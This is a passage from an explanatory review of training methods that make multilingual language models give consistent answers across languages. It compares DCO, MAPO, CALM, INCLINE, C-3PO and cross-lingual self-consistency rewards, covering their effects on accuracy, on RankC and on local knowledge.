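If both β values are 1, we multiply the two probabilities for each city. Canberra gets 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, Sydney gets 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075 and Melbourne gets 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. After rescaling, both languages give Canberra 80%, Sydney 19% and Melbourne 1%. The top answer is now the one from the language in which the model was more confident. If the model had instead given Sydney 90% in Spanish and the other two cities 5% each, Sydney would have come first with 76% in both languages.

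To reach this compromise, DCO minimises the following for each English question:

D₁ = Σ | z(y₁ | x₁) − β₁ log ρ(y₂ | x₂) − log ρ(y₁ | x₁) |

Here x₁ and y₁ are the question and an answer in English, and x₂ and y₂ are the same question and answer in Spanish. The sum covers all candidate answers, ρ is again the original model, and *z* is the raw score that the model being trained assigns to an answer before the scores are converted to probabilities. A matching term, D₂, covers the Spanish question, and the full objective adds the averages of the two terms. DCO needs no answer key, but this form assumes the translations are exact.

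Favoring the language in which the model is more confident makes sense only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Liu and colleagues checked this for a Qwen 2.5 model on a general knowledge exam by measuring *entropy*, which is higher when the model's probabilities are more spread out. Entropy averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. But a model can also be confidently wrong, for example about a claim that state media have repeated thousands of times, and DCO could then spread that claim to other languages.

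The β values control which language changes more. Liu and colleagues tested three settings on exam questions in English and Swahili. The model started out much weaker in Swahili.

| Setting | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) | RankC after training (49.4 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| Pull English towards Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |
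| Pull Swahili towards English | about 0 | +4.2 | 56.6 |

Of the three settings, the one that reduced accuracy the most also had the highest RankC, a score for how similarly a model ranks answers in two languages. A developer who chose a setting by consistency alone would have picked that one.

### Comparing the four methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested INCLINE, CALM, DCO and the simpler version of MAPO under the same conditions on three small, freely downloadable models (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse). The training questions were facts to complete (such as "The capital of Italy is"), a general knowledge exam, or questions about common sense. The researchers trained each model either on English and one other language or on all the languages together.

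| Change for Qwen 2.5 (points), RankC / accuracy | Facts | Exam | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLINE (two languages) | −3.2 / −2.8 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.3 / −0.4 |
| MAPO (joint) | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
| CALM (joint) | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| DCO (joint) | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |

DCO raised RankC in all 18 combinations of model, question set and training setup, and accuracy in 17 of them. On the exam, Qwen's RankC rose much more than its accuracy, so some of the RankC gain probably came from ranking wrong answers more similarly.

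MAPO worked better than DCO for Qwen on facts, but with only two languages it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11.3 points on the exam and 12.6 on common sense. Qi and colleagues suggest that preferring the English answer works when the answer is a meaningful word, such as "Rome", but is fragile when it is only an option letter, such as "B".

CALM's gains were smaller than in the original study, perhaps because Qi and colleagues included more languages in which the models are weak. The answer that won the vote was right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and question set. INCLINE's original gains did not replicate, and it lowered Aya's accuracy on facts by 16 points. Qi and colleagues think this may be because INCLINE is sensitive to its settings and to the sentences used to fit the matrices.

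The comparison favours DCO in one respect, because DCO trains a model to match the rankings of candidate answers that RankC compares. Qi also jointly led the development of DCO. The accuracy gains are therefore important evidence, since a model can't raise its accuracy just by ranking answers the same way in every language.

The improvements transferred poorly to other tasks. Training on facts with MAPO or DCO hardly changed consistency on the exam. DCO training on common sense raised RankC on the exam by 4 to 7 points, but the common-sense test and the exam both use option letters. Liu and colleagues had reported better transfer after training a model on only 390 economics questions, which raised its RankC by about 10 or 11 points in subjects such as anatomy and mathematics. The questions in all these subjects came from the same exam, so the two results are compatible. A model may partly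 be learning to handle a question format consistently, which wouldn't help someone who asks for advice in ordinary sentences.

INCLINE produced the clearest example of worthless consistency. After the researchers fitted it on facts, Aya started choosing the same letter for nearly every exam question. Its RankC on the exam rose by 26.5 points, while its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing.

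### Do local answers survive?

A method that makes a model's answers more alike across languages could remove differences that people need. Qi and colleagues tested for this with GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about local facts and customs with fixed candidate answers. MAPO and DCO caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even for Qwen on the questions whose correct answers differ between languages. INCLINE lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points when it was fitted on facts.

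They then tested DCO on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, and let the models answer freely. Non-English accuracy mostly changed by less than one point, but Gemma 3 lost 4.3 points after training on common sense. DCO may therefore damage local answers more in ordinary conversation than multiple-choice tests suggest.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) found a more consistent trade-off. It tested four other ways of bringing languages closer together in a Gemma model, including training on translated instructions and pushing the model's internal activity towards English. All four raised average scores on general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered average scores on BLEnD, by up to 3.4 points.

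The two studies used different methods, so they don't contradict each other. Qi and colleagues trained models to agree on particular questions with one right answer. Han and colleagues mostly tested methods that bring languages closer together in general, which may be more likely to affect local knowledge.

Han and colleagues recovered part of the loss by steering the model at two depths. Pushing the model's activity towards English worked best at layer 20 of 48, while pushing it towards local answers worked best at layer 28. Doing both improved general and local scores, which suggests that some of the local knowledge was still in the model but had become harder to reach. Models with the strongest alignment training recovered less.

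Another option is to require less agreement between languages. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes training small Qwen 3.5 models so that German or Hindi matches English only in how strongly the model's probabilities favour a claim being true. The training does not constrain other differences between the languages.

Both BLEnD tests of local knowledge removed country names from the questions, so the language was the only clue to the place. A model that gave a Korean answer to every question in Korean would do well, even though a Korean speaker in Chicago might need a different answer. The tests can therefore show whether a model still guesses the place from the language, but not whether it would use a place the person had stated.

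### Training for the same answer to the same person

Resck and colleagues designed C-3PO for questions that have no single right answer, asked by a user who has stated an identity. An example is the British user who gets Shakespeare as the answer when asking in English and Cervantes when asking in Spanish.

Resck and colleagues built the training pairs from multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages. If a question is about a famous writer and the model answers Shakespeare in five languages, Cervantes in Spanish and other writers in the remaining two, Shakespeare becomes the consensus because it is the most common answer. A consensus answer must appear in at least two languages and can't be tied for first place.

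The Spanish training pair then marks Shakespeare as better than Cervantes. In English, where the model already chose Shakespeare, the pair uses a random alternative as the worse answer. C-3PO also drops some questions so that the training doesn't mostly correct the languages that disagree most often. It then applies DPO to all eight versions of a question together.

C-3PO raised kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, by 0.07 to 0.10 in three models. For example, Qwen 2.5's kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.41. But these prompts stated no nationality, and Resck and colleagues say that adapting to the language is often appropriate in that case. When the prompts did state one, which is more relevant to the British user, the average gain over the untrained model was 0.05 to 0.09.

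The training pairs also create a risk for users from other countries. The questions name no country, so a pair with Shakespeare as the preferred answer teaches the model to give that answer to British and Mexican users alike. After training, the share of Llama 3.1's answers that matched the user's stated nationality fell from 49.9% to 43.1%. Its BLEnD score also fell by 7.8 points on questions about the countries in the training data and by 5.5 points on questions about other countries. Gemma 2's losses were smaller, and Qwen hardly changed. A version of C-3PO with a softer consensus recovered most of Llama's losses.

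Resck and colleagues also examined where in the model the answers diverge. They passed each layer's intermediate result directly to the model's output stage to get a provisional answer. In Llama, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt language became much more common in the later layers, around 22 to 25, where the answers were also settling into their final form.

For every country except Algeria, the rise was steepest in the language associated with that country. Qwen and Gemma showed a similar pattern with more exceptions. This suggests the language affects the choice of answer late in the process, but reading out provisional answers doesn't prove what causes the change. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activity at those layers and see whether the final answer changes.

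### Rewarding agreement in mathematics

Rewarding agreement across languages can also improve reasoning. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Each answer's reward is the logarithm of the share of answers, across all the languages, that match it. For the question about Australia, the shares are 52% for Canberra, 40% for Sydney and 8% for Melbourne, so the rewards are about −0.66, −0.92 and −2.48. Canberra gets the highest reward even though the method doesn't use an answer key.

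They started with 1,000 school mathematics problems in English and had the model translate them itself. Average accuracy on a similar test in many languages rose by 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 points for three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models also improved on harder mathematics and on science questions they hadn't trained on, though by less. However, the middle-sized model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

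The researchers also compared three ways of rewarding agreement between answers. For the middle-sized model, rewarding agreement within each language raised accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.6% for agreement across all languages and 61.0% for agreement with the English answers. English did slightly better, probably because the model started out much stronger in English. For the smallest model, agreement across all languages came out slightly ahead.

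Mathematics suits this method because correct solutions lead to the same number, while mistakes often lead to different ones. Agreement is weaker evidence when many people share a misconception, as with Sydney, or when governments promote the same false claim in several languages.

### Rewarding localization as well

A model also needs to learn when its answers should differ. One way to teach both is to combine each language with each place in the training pairs. For "What number do I call for an ambulance?", the pairs could look like this:

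| Better answer, worse answer | "I'm in Spain" | "I'm in Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in Spanish | 112, not 119 | 119, not 112 |
| Asked in Japanese | 112, not 119 | 119, not 112 |

A model that chooses the number based on the question's language gets two of the four cases wrong, and so does a model that always gives the same number. Only a model that uses the stated place gets all four right. The answers have to come from official sources, because taking the most common answer across languages could give the wrong number for both countries.

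The training should also include prompts that mention a location that doesn't affect the answer, such as "I'm in Japan. When did the Berlin Wall fall?" Otherwise the model might learn to adapt every answer to the user's location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of models mentioning a user's location in replies to requests that had nothing to do with it.

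None of the studies above trained a model on such a grid. The closest test is *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which pretrained small models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. It then asked them questions such as which agency publishes the census, naming first one country and then another. The larger model switched towards the right answer on 24.1% of these pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the same articles without labels.

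Labelling the text helped a little, but the model still failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. The experiment tests localization, but because all the text was in English, it doesn't test whether the model would ignore an irrelevant change of language.

Developers could also remove slanted text from each language before pretraining. The Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues tested only the reverse, by adding Chinese state media articles. Its results make removal promising, but they don't show how much it would help or what useful knowledge the model would lose.

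Developers could also write a rule against drift into a model's specification and grade answers against it during post-training. OpenAI's Model Spec already has a related rule about truthfulness and objectivity. No published experiment seems to have compared drift in two copies of a model, one trained with such a rule and one without. If the graded examples were all in English, the model might fail to apply the rule in Hindi.

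Developers could also reward a model for asking where someone is when the answer depends on it. Wang and Suresh recommend such questions, but the training methods above don't test them and could discourage them. If a model replied "Which country are you in?" to one of C-3PO's multiple-choice questions, the method would count the reply as invalid and train the model to choose the consensus answer instead. To avoid this, developers could mark asking as the better reply when the person hasn't said where they are, and answering directly as better when they have.

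### From small models to frontier ones

The experiments on making answers agree used models with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Leading commercial models are presumably much larger and start from a different level of consistency. In joint training, DCO raised average RankC on the exam by 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 but by only 2.7 points for the newer Qwen 3 model of the same size, which was already more consistent and so had less room to improve.

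The mathematics results suggest the opposite, since larger models gained more from being rewarded for agreement. But even the largest started at only 55% on school problems. Bajpai and colleagues found that reasoning in newer models already carries over almost fully from English to other languages, so this training may have little left to improve in them. GPT-5.4's answers on the Swiss votes also matched almost every time already, which leaves little to gain on questions like those.

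For these models, it matters more whether training can fix omissions and slanted accounts in free text. Liu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning in a small follow-up experiment, but they still compared final numbers or option letters. C-3PO improved agreement in free replies in 29 of 30 comparisons, but the replies were short answers about everyday life.

To train for consistent advice, a developer could start with business plans that have known faults. Each training pair would contain two equally polite replies, and the better one would state the most serious fault plainly. After training the model on these pairs in several languages, the developer could give it new plans in Hindi and Russian and count how often it mentions the main fault in each language. The test should include languages left out of training, since a developer can't write pairs for every language people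 use.
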